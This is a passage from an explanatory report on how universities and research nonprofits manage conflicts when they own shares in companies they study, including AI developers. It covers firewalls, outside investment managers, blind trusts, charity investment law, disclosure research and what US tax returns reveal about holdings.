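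A provost, vice provost or vice chancellor decided whether to accept shares in a start-up. The inventor's school or department could have its own financial interest, because it received part of the licensing income and sometimes helped pay for licensing and developing the product. The investment managers eventually took over the shares, but at different times. One university's technology transfer office kept them until the company went public. Another had guidelines for placing them in escrow, where a third party holds them temporarily. The others transferred them after signing the license. Some officials told GAO they were not sure what the investment managers then did with the shares.

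The universities also limited how much of a start-up they would own. Four set a maximum between 2 and 20 percent, and the fifth said only that its stake should not exceed 49 percent. Two refused to take seats on start-ups' boards or to use their voting rights. These limits reduce a university's control over the company, but not necessarily how much money it could lose. A 49 percent stake in a $2 million start-up is worth $980,000, while a 2 percent stake in a $100 billion company is worth $2 billion.

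### What the usual structure blocks

A firewall might have to block three things:

- **Instructions:** people responsible for investments tell researchers what to study, drop or soften.
- **Confidential findings:** unpublished results reach people who trade the organization's shares.
- **Knowledge of holdings:** researchers learn what the organization owns and adjust their work without being asked.

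The usual structure works well against direct instructions from investment managers. They have no authority over scientists, so a scientist can refuse and report an improper request. The structure does not stop pressure from research officials who care about the institution's finances. Resnik gives a hypothetical example in which a university owns stock in a company sponsoring a medical device trial. The vice president for research and the dean of the medical school write to the ethics committee in support of the trial and ask to attend the review meeting. Committee members fear for their careers if they object. Separating the investment office from research does not prevent this pressure, because the investment office played no part in it.

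Resnik recommends rules that protect the committee. Its meetings can be confidential, only members and people they invite should attend, and the minutes should not show who said what. A panel that reviews a nonprofit's reports before publication could use the same rules.

Confidential findings can cross the usual firewall more easily. The AAU's conditions don't cover what researchers may tell investment managers. The condition that rules out special restrictions could increase the risk, because it suggests that managers should be free to trade a studied firm's shares until the day a report comes out. By 2001, two of the five universities that GAO visited were reconsidering their role in start-ups, including the use of nonpublic information to manage shares in those companies.

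The usual structure doesn't reliably stop researchers from learning about holdings either. Most investigators at four of the five universities GAO examined reportedly did not know what their employer owned, but the AAU's conditions do not require universities to keep this information from them. Two of the universities published general information about their investments online, without specific amounts.

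It would also be a problem if investment and research staff knew nothing of each other's decisions, because somebody has to notice when the organization owns shares in a firm it is about to study. Resnik points out that no single person or office may know about all of a university's conflicting interests. One person could compare the holdings with the planned projects and report any matches to the conflict committee. That person should have no part in choosing investments or approving research. Publishing the holdings would make the comparison easier, but every researcher could then see what the organization owns.

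### Trading on unpublished findings

US law generally forbids insider trading, which includes trading a company's shares on the basis of important nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. The ban covers private sales of unlisted shares as well as trades on an exchange.

A research organization is most exposed when the firm it studies has given it confidential access. Suppose the nonprofit with $30 million of shares in an AI developer agrees to test the developer's next model in confidence. Its researchers find a serious fault. A week before they publish, the finance officer hears about the fault and sells $10 million of the shares. If the price then falls by 20 percent, the nonprofit has avoided a $2 million loss, which the buyer bears instead. The nonprofit has probably broken both the law and its agreement with the developer.

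The law is more permissive when an organization draws its own conclusions from public information. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, often bet against a company before publishing critical research about it, and this is generally legal if the research is honest. An employee who secretly trades on an employer's unpublished report faces more legal risk, because the information belongs to the employer. But even a lawful trade could badly damage a nonprofit's reputation. Readers would wonder whether the nonprofit had timed its report to suit the trade, and companies might stop giving it access.

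A good firewall can help in court. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, an organization has a defense if the person who decided on the trade did not know the inside information and the organization had reasonable policies to prevent trading on it. Without a firewall, the sale by the finance officer in the example could look like insider trading. Even if the officer had planned for months to sell shares to pay salaries, the officer would have to prove it.

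A conflict committee that learns of a damaging finding and tells the organization to sell its shares before publication may be ordering an illegal trade. The organization should therefore make any decision to sell either before the research begins or after the findings are public. Waiting leaves the conflict in place for the whole study, so deciding earlier is usually better.

### Three hard cases

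If a nonprofit's executive director approves every report and also sits on its investment committee, the arrangement fails the AAU's condition that the committee have no control over programs. The AAMC's rule would forbid a dean from holding both roles, but it accepts some overlap at the very top of an institution. The simplest solution is for the director to leave the investment committee, since trustees can choose investments more easily than they can run a research program. The director would no longer decide on trades, but would still know roughly what the nonprofit owned and how much its budget depended on those holdings.

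A case from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shows this limit, although it concerned an official's own shares. Sally Rockey of the National Institutes of Health described it at the symposium reported by Harvard Law School. The center's president, Ronald DePinho, obtained a waiver from the University of Texas system for his ties to three companies. He could keep his shares if he gave up control of them by putting them in a blind trust. But a person who puts shares into a blind trust knows which shares went in, and can reasonably assume that the trust still holds some of them until the trustee has had time to sell.

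**A widely known holding.** Bok also compared two university investments at the symposium. A venture capital firm set up in Harvard Medical School invested outside investors' money in faculty discoveries. Its administration was completely separate from the university's, and top Harvard officials did not know which professors it had backed. Bok saw no significant risk in this arrangement. At another university, about 30 percent of the endowment was in one company. He thought a university in that position could be strongly tempted to help the professors involved succeed commercially, even if that meant compromising its normal academic standards.

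The venture firm's separation worked partly because Harvard had little of its own money at stake. When shares in one company make up 30 percent of an endowment, staff are likely to know about the holding from the accounts, the news or their colleagues, and they know their jobs may depend on it. The firewall can still stop instructions and improper trades, but researchers can see which results would be unwelcome without being told. Selling most of the shares is the only dependable remedy, because rules can't remove that knowledge.

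In a nonprofit with twenty people and one finance officer, that officer manages the brokerage account, prepares the budget for every project and attends the weekly staff meeting. The officer therefore knows which reports are coming and may hear their findings. The nonprofit has no departments, so it cannot separate investment work from research work by department.

The organization could keep unpublished findings out of staff meetings and shared folders, but small teams depend on open discussion, and somebody will eventually forget the rule. It is more realistic to take investment decisions away from the finance officer. A few trustees who do not see draft reports could set a fixed schedule, such as selling 5 percent of the original holding every quarter for five years, which the finance officer would only carry out. The trustees should set it when neither they nor the finance officer knows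 of any important unpublished finding, and should not change it when they hear of one. An outside manager could make the decisions instead. Under either arrangement, the other nineteen people would still know about the shares.

### Whether firewalls are too weak

Resnik doubts that even a legal boundary can end an institutional conflict. If a university sets up a private foundation to own its shares, the foundation's interests will stay close to the university's. The two may share board members, and their leaders will probably know and influence each other. This criticism applies even more strongly to a barrier between two offices in the same building.

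He still recommends such foundations because they can soften the effect of financial interests and protect university decisions from direct influence. This is a reasonable defense as long as the institution does not treat the firewall as a complete solution. *Conflict of Interest and the University*, an earlier paper he wrote with A. S. Shamoo, discusses firewalls alongside independent oversight boards and bans on some types of investment. An organization that sells most of its shares in a studied firm still needs to control who trades the rest.

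Other critics argue that universities do not separate their staff from their investments well enough. *When the business of the university is business all academics are suspect*, from New Zealand's Tertiary Education Union, describes a complaint that reached the European Ombudsman. The European Food Safety Authority had appointed an Oxford academic to a working group on the risks of food and feed from genetically modified animals. The academic did not declare that Oxford had a significant stake in a company developing genetically modified insects. The authority could not establish that Oxford had properly separated the academic from this interest.

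The Oxford case shows that a firewall is of little use to outsiders who can't check it. Oxford may have kept its investments entirely separate from the academic's work, but the food authority would have needed evidence of this, such as written rules, the names of the people who managed the stake, and a record of what the academic knew about it. The case doesn't show that the stake influenced the academic's advice, and a single case can't support the union's claim that universities in general fail to separate academics from institutional conflicts.

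## Handing investment decisions to outside managers

When an organization pays an independent firm to choose its investments, outsiders can check who the firm is, what its contract allows and who may give it instructions. The AAMC task force thought institutions could achieve "credible separation" if legally separate organizations managed their endowments and other investments, and if technology licensing stayed apart from the administration of research on people.

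### What the board still decides

The task force expected governing boards to keep overseeing their investment managers but let the managers choose individual securities. Boards usually also set the broad strategy, such as how much money to put into shares.

A board that asks its outside manager to keep a particular donor's shares has moved from oversight into management, even if it never places an order itself. A conflict can also arise when the board only oversees the manager. Suppose a nonprofit that studies AI developers hires a fund that has half its money in three of them. The nonprofit now has a large stake in firms it studies, although it chose only the manager and none of the securities.

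Schanzenbach and Sitkoff note in *Divesting University Endowments* (2026) that many outside funds pay their managers a percentage of the profits, and that universities can easily replace these managers because they are not employees. A manager paid this way has little reason to care what the university's researchers publish. But the threat of replacement gives the board influence over managers, and one who knows that the trustees are proud of a holding may hesitate to sell it.

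### From an internal office to outside funds

An internal investment office, whose staff may pick securities themselves, is the arrangement closest to the institution. According to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, the chief investment officer at a typical university reports to the board or its investment committee, and the president often has no direct authority over the endowment. The office is therefore more independent of the research administration than students and faculty might assume, but its staff still work for the same employer as the researchers.

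Some universities manage their endowments through a company they own. Duke transferred its endowment to a separate legal entity, which also manages the university's pension plan and its medical system's endowment. Such a company has its own staff and accounts and arguably meets the task force's test of legal separation. However, a university that owns its manager can normally replace the directors, so legal separation doesn't guarantee independence.

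Third-party funds put a university further from the shares, because they pool money from many investors, so the university owns part of a fund and the fund owns the shares. In the 1970s, universities typically held listed stocks and bonds directly. From the mid-1980s, many followed Yale into investments that are hard to sell, such as private equity, which need expertise that internal staff usually lack. MIT now uses 200 outside managers, compared with 80 people in its own investment office. Harvard, which long managed most of its endowment internally, has moved toward outside managers since 2017. Universities made this change mainly for financial reasons, so they adopted much of the task force's preferred structure without needing to be persuaded about conflicts of interest.

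Schanzenbach and Sitkoff used public filings to show how few listed securities five of the richest universities still hold directly. The figures are for 2025, except Princeton's, which come from a February 2024 filing.

| University | Endowment | Listed securities held directly | Their total value | Share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $56.9 billion | 18 | $2.1 billion | 3.70% |
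| Yale | $44.1 billion | 4 | $2.1 million | 0.005% |
| Stanford | $40.8 billion | 20 | $851 million | 2.09% |
| Princeton | $36.3 billion | 3 | $7,773 | 0.00002% |
| MIT | $27.4 billion | 10 | $920 million | 3.36% |

A small percentage of a large endowment can still be a lot of money. Stanford's 20 securities were worth an average of about $43 million, more than 400 times the AAMC's $100,000 threshold. The table also leaves out direct stakes in unlisted companies.

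Investing through outside funds weakens a conflict of interest partly because the institution doesn't know which companies it owns and partly because each holding is small. If an institute divides a $100 million endowment equally among 20 funds, and each fund invests equally in 50 different companies, the institute has $100,000 in each company. If one company failed completely, the institute would lose 0.1 percent of its endowment.

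Index funds buy the shares in a published list. This keeps holdings small, but anybody at the institute can work out how much of its endowment is in a studied firm, even though nobody there chose the holding. If the firm makes up 5 percent of an index and the institute has 40 percent of its endowment in a fund that tracks that index, 2 percent of the endowment is in that firm.

### Stanford's Merged Pool

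Stanford University's *Institutional Conflict of Interest in Research Involving Human Subjects* (2005, last revised July 2026) relies on outside managers. The Merged Pool is the main investment vehicle for Stanford's endowment. Stanford Management Company (SMC), a university body, oversees the pool, but third-party fund managers choose almost all its individual investments.

Stanford does not count any investment these managers make for the pool as an institutional conflict of interest. It reasons that the managers have no influence over university research and that university leaders outside SMC and its board do not know which investments the managers hold.

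This rule makes sense for thousands of small holdings, since reviewing each one would force the university to find out what it owned. But the exemption has no size limit. If one fund's early investment in a drug company grew until Stanford's stake was worth $2 billion, or about 5 percent of the endowment, the holding would still be exempt, even though university leaders would probably have read about it in the news. The second reason also depends on who sits on SMC's board. A board member with authority over research could know about the holdings and influence the work.

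SMC makes a few direct investments. Its firewall policy requires it to choose them independently and without knowledge of the university's human-subjects research. The policy should prevent SMC from trading on a trial's unpublished results, but it does much less to stop a dean from learning what SMC has bought, especially when the shares appear in a public filing.

Several of Stanford's schools and departments also have their own funds, which invest in private companies backed by venture capital. Volunteer boards of venture capitalists and other experts recommend the investments, and the head of the school or department, or a designee, approves each one. A dean can therefore have authority over both research and investments, which the AAMC task force wanted institutions to prevent. To address this, the university's chief conflicts officer reviews an investment once these funds have together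 put $150,000 or more into a company whose products or services could be tested on people.

Stanford's $150,000 threshold is based on what the funds paid, whereas the AAMC's is based on current value. A $100,000 investment in a start-up could grow to $20 million without reaching Stanford's threshold. Using cost is simpler for unlisted shares, which have no daily price, but the policy can exclude the investments that have made the most money.

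Stanford's rule on donated shares applies only when the company uses Stanford's intellectual property in a product that the university's researchers use in studies on people. It covers any gift of shares in a private company, and gifts of at least 1 percent of a public company. A donor could give $900 million of shares in a $100 billion public company without reaching that level. The rule also wouldn't apply to a company that Stanford researchers study if the company uses none of Stanford's intellectual property.

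### Blind trusts

In a blind trust, the owner gives assets to an independent trustee, who can sell them and buy others without telling the owner. The owner remains entitled to the money but gradually loses track of which investments produce it. As the case of MD Anderson's president showed, a new trust is not yet blind, because the owner knows what went into it.

Even later, an organization may be able to infer what the trust holds from its total value. Suppose a nonprofit puts $30 million of one company's shares into a blind trust, and a year later the share price jumps 20 percent in a week. If the trust's value also rises by 20 percent, the trustee has probably sold nothing. If it rises by 2 percent and other investments hardly moved, about a tenth of the trust is still in the company. A trustee can make this harder to infer by reporting the value only once a year.

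An earlier version of Stanford University's policy used something close to a blind trust for shares and royalties from licensing. If researchers planned to test a licensed product on people, Stanford normally moved its financial interest in the product to an account managed by a third party. Donated shares went there too if the company used Stanford's technology and took part in such research at the university. The policy barred the manager from learning unpublished results and Stanford from learning whether the manager had sold the interest.

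But the policy also barred the manager from selling unless a merger, a bankruptcy or a similar event forced a sale, so Stanford could assume that the shares were still in the account. The account mainly delayed the money. SMC could not release the proceeds until ten years after Stanford's researchers had published all the relevant results or the clinical trial research at Stanford had ended. A dean who expected to retire within ten years would have had less reason to care about the share price.

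The delay ended immediately if a US regulator approved the product for sale. A successful trial makes approval more likely, so it could both raise the value of Stanford's shares and release the money sooner. Stanford dropped this system in its 2026 revision, which it describes as replacing "rigid" restrictions with "tailored, risk-based" ones. The chief conflicts officer now reviews licensing interests. The officer can respond to the facts of a case, but the decision now depends on one university employee's judgment, which the earlier rule avoided.

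### A separate company with an independent board

An institution can be criticized for selling shares as well as for keeping them. The Harvard Crimson (1995) described a case from about ten years earlier that members of a Harvard committee did not want the university to repeat. The Massachusetts Eye and Ear Hospital had received shares in a start-up drug research company that one of its faculty members co-sponsored. After news reports that the company's work was going well, the share price rose sharply and the hospital sold. People could reasonably ask what the hospital had known about the research when it sold. That question would have been easier to answer if an outside manager had decided when to sell.

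According to the AAMC task force's summary, Hamilton Moses and Joseph Martin proposed in 2001 that institutions create a separate entity to hold and manage stakes in companies that sponsor their research. The entity would hold individuals' shares as well as the institution's, and a board with "wide representation", including people from outside the university, would oversee it. Martin was dean of Harvard Medical School and later joined the task force.

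The proposal deals with the start-up shares that endowment firewalls often don't cover. It also puts a professor's and the university's shares in the same company under one manager, so neither the professor nor the university could sell just before bad results came out.

A company that holds only stakes in research sponsors would be a risky investment, though, because everything it owned could depend on research at the university. The university would also know which stakes it had handed over, so the structure would do little to keep it ignorant of its holdings. It would presumably still receive the profits, so Resnik's doubts about private foundations apply here too. An outside majority on the board would help with decisions about selling and voting the shares, but the university would still have an interest in their price.

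### What US law asks of a charity

The *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006) is a model law on how charities should manage their investments. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) drafted it for states to enact, and nearly every US state has adopted a version. Delaware's version is in Title 12 of the Delaware Code.

The act allows a charity to delegate investment management to an outside agent if doing so is prudent. The charity must take reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the agent's actions. A charity that does this is not liable for the agent's decisions. According to the act's official comments, a charity cannot delegate decisions about how much to spend, so the board of a nonprofit with a blind trust would still need to know roughly how much money the nonprofit had.

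Trustees have a duty to review an agent's work, and those who never asked any questions would have trouble showing that they had monitored the manager. They could probably do this monitoring without a list of companies, by examining returns, fees and measures of risk. For example, a manager could report that the largest holding was 4 percent of the fund without naming it, and an outside auditor could check that figure. The act doesn't specify how much detail a review needs, so a charity that wanted this arrangement should get legal advice.

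A charity must also diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that special circumstances make it better not to. According to the comments, this decision must rest on the charity's needs and not solely on the donor's benefit, but a charity may sometimes keep donated shares in the hope of further gifts from the same donor. Although lawful, keeping shares for this reason worsens a research organization's conflict of interest, because the organization then has both the share price and the donor's goodwill to protect.

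Within a reasonable time after receiving property, a charity must decide whether to keep or sell it and carry out that decision. The act sets no number of days and does not require a sale. Keeping the property indefinitely can be prudent, and under Delaware's version of the act, a court judges the decision by what was known at the time. The rule helps manage conflicts because a board cannot lawfully keep a large block of shares by never discussing it. A conflict committee could ask to advise the board before it decides.

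If a bank or another trustee that is not a charity holds the shares, the model act no longer applies to the fund, but trust law imposes similar duties. For example, section 16049 of the California Probate Code requires a trustee to review the assets within a reasonable time after receiving them and decide which to keep and which to sell. Moving donated shares into a blind trust therefore changes who has to make that decision.

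### When one known gift dominates the portfolio

Suppose an institute with a $10 million endowment receives $40 million of one AI developer's shares and places them with an outside manager the same day. The manager may be independent, but everyone at the institute knows that 80 percent of the endowment is in one company. A 20 percent fall in the share price would cost the institute $8 million, almost as much as the endowment was worth before the gift.

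Outside management still has some value. Nobody at the institute can time a sale around an unpublished report, and the person who trades the shares cannot give researchers orders. A manager with full discretion also has good financial reasons to diversify. If the manager sells a quarter of the original shares each year and prices stay the same, the holding falls to 60 percent of the endowment after one year and 40 percent after two. The conflict weakens each year, mostly because the holding shrinks and partly because the staff are less sure of its size.

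The institute could speed this up by instructing the manager at the start to sell all the shares within six months. Under the AAMC task force's definition, that instruction is a management decision because it concerns an individual security. A strict rule against such decisions would rule out the institute's most useful instruction. A better rule would allow the board one decision to sell, made before it knows of any important unpublished finding, and leave the timing of each trade to the manager.

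### When nobody may sell the shares

An outside manager can do little with shares that cannot be sold. A lock-up agreement prevents existing shareholders from selling for a period after a company lists on an exchange, and unlisted companies often restrict transfers, sometimes for years. The manager can still vote the shares and decide when to sell once the restriction ends, which keeps those decisions away from the research staff. But a blind trust cannot become blind while the restriction lasts, because its owner knows that the trustee has sold nothing.

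Donors' restrictions work differently, because the law offers ways to remove them. Under the NCCUSL act, the written terms of a gift can override the duty to diversify. A donor's spoken request to keep the shares does not legally bind the charity. A charity that accepted a written restriction can ask the donor to release it in writing. If the donor refuses or has died, a court can modify a restriction that has become impracticable or wasteful, or that impairs the management of the fund. The charity must notify the state attorney general, who can take part in the case. In Delaware, a charity can release a restriction without the donor or a court only if, among other conditions, the fund is worth less than $25,000 and is more than 20 years old.

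None of this removes a restriction that the company itself has imposed, since the act deals with the terms of gifts. The institute can still prepare to sell when it is allowed to. Some unlisted companies occasionally let shareholders sell to selected buyers, and the institute could give its manager a standing instruction to sell as many shares as possible each time. If the board writes this instruction when it accepts the gift, nobody has to decide during a sensitive study whether to sell.

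### When the institution excludes a studied firm

An institution can also tell its outside managers not to buy shares in a firm it studies. It then knows that it holds no shares in that firm. This protects better against conflicts of interest than not knowing whether it holds any, provided it really holds none.

Excluding particular companies is hard with outside funds. A fund that pools money from many investors will rarely drop a company because one investor asks. The institution may have to leave the fund or pay for a separate account, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff conclude that reliance on outside managers has made exclusions more costly. Stanford's earlier policy accepted a partial solution. The Stanford Management Company kept a list of prohibited stocks for its outside managers. Once it learned that researchers were testing a licensed product on people, it also stopped buying shares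 in the licensee for accounts it controlled. But the policy acknowledged that pooled funds might own the same companies. An institution that invests in such funds should not tell the public that it owns no shares in those companies.

An exclusion can also reveal confidential information. If a nonprofit adds one AI developer to its exclusion list a month before publishing a critical report, the manager may guess that criticism is coming and sell that developer's shares for other clients. Excluding a single company can also create a new bias, because the nonprofit may still own shares in a rival that would benefit from the report. Both problems are smaller if the nonprofit excludes every company that builds frontier AI models and changes the list only on a fixed date each year.

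Trustees also need a legal basis for excluding investments that might make money. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue that a university can exclude investments for nonfinancial reasons only if doing so is consistent with its charitable purpose and has a reasonable effect on the whole portfolio. They think even a very small exclusion by a university would probably breach the trustees' duties under current practice. However, the campaigns they examine, over matters such as fossil fuels and Israel, mostly ask universities to pursue aims outside research and education.

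A nonprofit that exists to assess AI developers has a much better case, because the exclusion protects the independence of its main work. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff suggest asking whether the organization could lawfully have spent money directly on the same purpose. This nonprofit could certainly pay outside experts to check its reports for bias. It would still have to consider the financial cost, because some AI developers are among the largest listed companies in the world, and a fund without them could earn much more or much less than the market for years.

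## Disclosing what the institution owns

Firewalls and outside managers work inside an organization, where readers can't see them. Readers depend on what the organization tells them, and people use the word "disclosure" for three different acts:

- reporting a holding to an internal body, usually the conflict committee
- stating the holding in a particular publication about the studied firm
- publishing a list of everything the organization owns

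An internal report allows somebody to stop a project or sell the shares before the research begins, but outsiders learn nothing from it. A statement in a publication reaches people about to rely on that work, but it can't cover work that was never published. Suppose a nonprofit owns $30 million of shares in one AI developer and has published critical reports on all of that developer's rivals but none on the developer itself. A rule that requires disclosing only shares in the firms studied would not require any of those reports to mention the holding. A reader with a full list of the nonprofit's investments could notice that it had published nothing on the developer whose shares it owns.

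### What the university associations asked for

The first of the AAU's three rules for institutional conflicts is "disclose always," which universities put into practice through internal reporting. The AAU advised each university to decide which officials must report their interests, for example once a year, and which shareholdings, royalties and related research projects must go to its review group. It also wanted universities to publish their conflict policies, including who discloses what to whom, but a university could follow all of this advice without telling readers which companies it partly owned.

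The AAU asked individual researchers to report related financial interests to journals when they submit a manuscript and to the audience when they present results. It set no matching rule for a university that owns shares related to the research, although its checklist for campus leaders includes a question about whether study volunteers learn of the institution's interests.

A year later, the AAMC task force closed much of this gap for research on people. It said that an institution with an interest that triggers a review should disclose that interest to the ethics board, to the research subjects and "in all publications", unless it has eliminated the conflict through recusal or other means. The ethics board decides the form and content of the disclosure. An official's personal interest need not be disclosed if the official has formally recused themselves from everything that might affect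 the research.

This rule depends on the same triggers, so it has the same gaps. A paper would not have to mention a sponsor's shares if the university had bought them on the open market. The rule also applies to one project at a time, so it never produces a public list of holdings.

The 2008 joint report added a list of the audiences an institution should inform and the detail it should give them. It also warned that disclosure alone is very rarely adequate.

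### What journals and conferences ask authors

A journal's disclosure form usually determines which disclosures appear beside a paper. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reproduces two questions that the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* asked authors between 2014 and 2018. The questions come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' standard form, which more than 5,400 other medical journals also required.

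The first question was whether "any authors or their institutions" had received grants, fees, equipment or other support for the submitted work. The second covered only the authors' own financial relationships over the previous 36 months, with stock and stock options among the examples. An author therefore had to report a company's grant to the university for the study, but not the university's $5 million of shares in the same company.

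The form did advise authors to err on the side of full disclosure, so a careful author could have added the employer's shares in the text box. But in an institution with a good firewall, the author may not know about the shares, and someone who does would have to supply the wording.

AI conferences mostly deal with conflicts of interest when they assign reviewers, so that nobody judges a close colleague's paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest, also has authors declare their funding and any related financial activities outside the submitted work. An author could easily think this covers only their own finances, not their institution's. Many nonprofits publish reports on their own websites, where no editor asks about conflicts of interest.

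### Why telling readers is rarely enough

Disclosing a holding helps readers only if they can judge how far to discount the findings. John and colleagues tested whether expert readers do this. Over almost four years, they randomly assigned reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* either to receive the authors' conflict disclosures by email or to review the manuscript without them. Each manuscript in the analysis had at least one reviewer from each group. The 838 reviewers did not know who the authors were.

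On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who received the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had reported a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the disclosure and 2.85 without it. That difference is small enough to be chance, and scores would have been lower with the disclosure if it had made reviewers more skeptical. The reviewers said that conflicts mattered and believed they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given in the other group, they gave almost the same scores.

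*Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), a news release from UCSF, where one of the researchers works, suggests a likely reason is that reviewers have no clear guidelines on how a conflict should change their evaluation. A reviewer who learns that an author owns shares in a drug company doesn't know whether to take off half a point, two points or nothing.

The trial doesn't prove the reviewers were wrong, because they had full manuscripts, and a reviewer who finds the methods sound may be right to ignore who benefits. Readers of a nonprofit's report on a company often can't check it this way, because the evidence may be confidential. They therefore have more reason to adjust for a conflict of interest, but less information to help them do it. They may also react more strongly to a disclosure than reviewers do. In most of the earlier studies that John and colleagues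 cite, clinicians rated short fictional abstracts as less credible when a conflict was disclosed, but those clinicians knew they were in an experiment.

Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person who makes it. In laboratory games, advisors helped other people estimate quantities such as the value of a jar of coins or the sale price of a house, and earned more when those people guessed too high. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) identify two ways disclosing this incentive can lead to more biased advice. Advisors may feel less obliged to hold back once they have given a warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate to compensate because they expect recipients to discount the advice. Disclosure then does net harm if recipients don't discount the advice enough.

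Suppose a company's product deserves a safety score of 60 out of 100, and a nonprofit that owns shares in the company gives it 70 without meaning to be generous. A reader who doesn't know about the shares accepts the score and is off by 10 points. Suppose instead that the nonprofit discloses the shares, its internal reviewers become less strict because readers have been warned, and the score rises to 76. A reader who subtracts 5 points for the conflict gets 71 and is off by 11 points, one more than without the disclosure.

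Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three sets in which disclosure reduced bias when advisors had a reputation to protect, when their audience could punish bad advice, or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to recognize. Advisors often knew the narrow range in which the true value lay, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. Real conflicts more often bias people who believe what they are saying, and nobody can prove that their advice was dishonest.

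Cain helped run the experiments that this review defends, but the objection is a good one and applies to much of what a research organization does. Outsiders may catch a false number in a report but can rarely show that a lead author chose the milder of two reasonable summaries because the employer owns shares in the firm. Still, reputation probably matters more to a research organization than to an advisor in a one-hour experiment, because the organization publishes for years to many of the same readers.

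Cain and Banker describe another effect of disclosure. People who learn of an adviser's conflict feel pressure to follow the advice anyway, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure weakens when they can ignore the advice privately, so it should hardly affect someone reading a report alone, but it could affect an official whom the nonprofit's staff brief in person.

### Why silence is worse

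Disclosing a holding may make some readers trust a sound report less, but an organization that conceals it because of these findings can lose its reputation. If a journalist later discovered the holding, readers would reasonably ask why the organization had left it out, and would start to doubt its earlier reports as well. The organization couldn't repair this damage by pointing out that disclosure works badly in experiments.

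Disclosure is useful even when ordinary readers don't adjust for it. It may lead another research group to repeat the work, or a government to seek a second opinion. It may also change the organization's own behavior, because a board that has to disclose a $30 million holding in every report on a company has a good reason to sell the shares.

A board may disclose its shares instead of selling them. Cain and Banker think the most consequential harm from disclosure may also be the simplest, which is that institutions rely on it instead of reducing their conflicts. A conflict committee can guard against this by deciding what to do about a holding as if nobody would ever read the disclosure, and then requiring the disclosure as well.

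### What US tax returns show

US nonprofits already have to publish some information about their investments. Most research nonprofits are public charities, which draw money from many sources and file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, file Form 990-PF. Anyone can read either return.

Schedule D is a supplement to Form 990 that covers investments. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024), it shows endowments only as totals, such as the opening balance, gifts, investment returns and spending. A separate part covers "other securities", which include closely held stock (broadly, shares that do not trade on a public market) and some large holdings of listed stock. A nonprofit must complete this part if these securities make up at least 5 percent of its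 total assets, but for most of the holdings it only has to describe the type of investment.

Donated shares appear on Schedule M, which covers gifts other than cash. The IRS's (2023) form has one line for publicly traded securities, one for closely held stock, and two for other kinds. On each line, the nonprofit enters the number of gifts, their total value and the method used to value them. The IRS's *2008 Schedule M (Form 990) Instructions* (2008), a draft from the form's first year, counts each separate gift as one item, however many shares it contains. An engineer's gift of 10,000 shares in an AI developer would add one to the count and its value to the total. Readers couldn't rely on the donor's name to identify the company either, because public charities can withhold donors' names from the public copy of their returns.

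Private foundations disclose more. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* include a balance-sheet line for corporate stock. The attached schedule should list each security the foundation held at the end of the year, according to Tax990's *What information must be mentioned in the schedule(s)* (2024), a help page from a tax software company. Readers can usually find a foundation's direct stake in a particular company, but a stake held through a pooled fund would appear under the fund's name.

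| Holding | Where it appears | Must the return name the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's unlisted shares, held as an investment | Schedule D, if "other securities" reach 5% of assets | No, only the type of investment |
| Charity's listed shares, worth 5% of its assets or less | In a total for all listed securities | No |
| Charity's listed shares, worth more than 5% of its assets | Schedule D | Unclear |
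| Charity's listed shares, at least 5% of all shares of that class | Schedule D | Yes, with the number of shares |
| Shares donated to a charity | Schedule M | No |
| Private foundation's directly held shares | List attached to Form 990-PF | Yes |

The third row is unclear because the IRS tells charities to list each class of stock that exceeds 5 percent of their assets, but explicitly requires the name and number of shares only for the fourth row. That requirement will almost never apply to shares in a large AI developer. If a developer is worth $100 billion and has one class of shares, a nonprofit would have to own 5 percent of them, worth $5 billion.

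Smaller holdings can matter a great deal without appearing separately. A nonprofit with $50 million in assets and a $10 million annual budget could own $2 million of a listed developer's shares, worth a fifth of a year's spending, and include them in a general total. If it owned $40 million of an unlisted developer's shares, Schedule D could show $40 million of closely held stock without naming the developer.

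What a charity must disclose can also depend on why it bought the shares. The IRS has a separate category for program-related investments, which a nonprofit makes mainly to advance its mission and not to earn income. If these reach 5 percent of total assets, the nonprofit must identify each US organization in which it has invested. A nonprofit that bought a developer's shares to influence the developer's safety practices might therefore have to name the developer, while one that held the same shares for profit might not.

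Tax returns also arrive late. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December has until May to file and can extend this to November, so a gift of shares received in January may not appear in a public return for 22 months. The return shows what the nonprofit held at the end of the year, so the investments listed would not include shares that it received in February and sold in October, after publishing a report on the company in June. For these reasons, a research nonprofit that wants readers to know about its stake in a studied firm has to tell them itself.

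### When disclosure undoes a blind arrangement

A blind trust or an outside manager protects research partly by keeping staff from knowing what the organization owns. Publishing a list of holdings removes that protection, because researchers can read it too. Even if a nonprofit discloses its shares in a developer in only one report, every researcher who later works on that developer will know.

This matters less for a large holding that the staff already know about. Keeping it off the list would mostly hide it from readers.

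It is worth keeping a nonprofit unaware of small holdings that an independent manager chose. Without naming any company, the nonprofit can publish facts that help outsiders judge the arrangement, such as who the manager is, who may give the manager instructions, and the largest share of the portfolio that one company may make up. For a $20 million portfolio, a limit of 0.5 percent would cap each holding at $100,000, and an auditor could check compliance. If a holding grew past the limit, the manager would have to sell the excess or the nonprofit would have to add the company to its public list.

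A conflict officer can check planned reports against a list of the institution's holdings without showing researchers the list. The AAMC task force suggested a similar arrangement for ethics boards. The board's administrator could keep a list of research sponsors in which members had a significant financial interest, and use it to make sure those members stepped aside when necessary.

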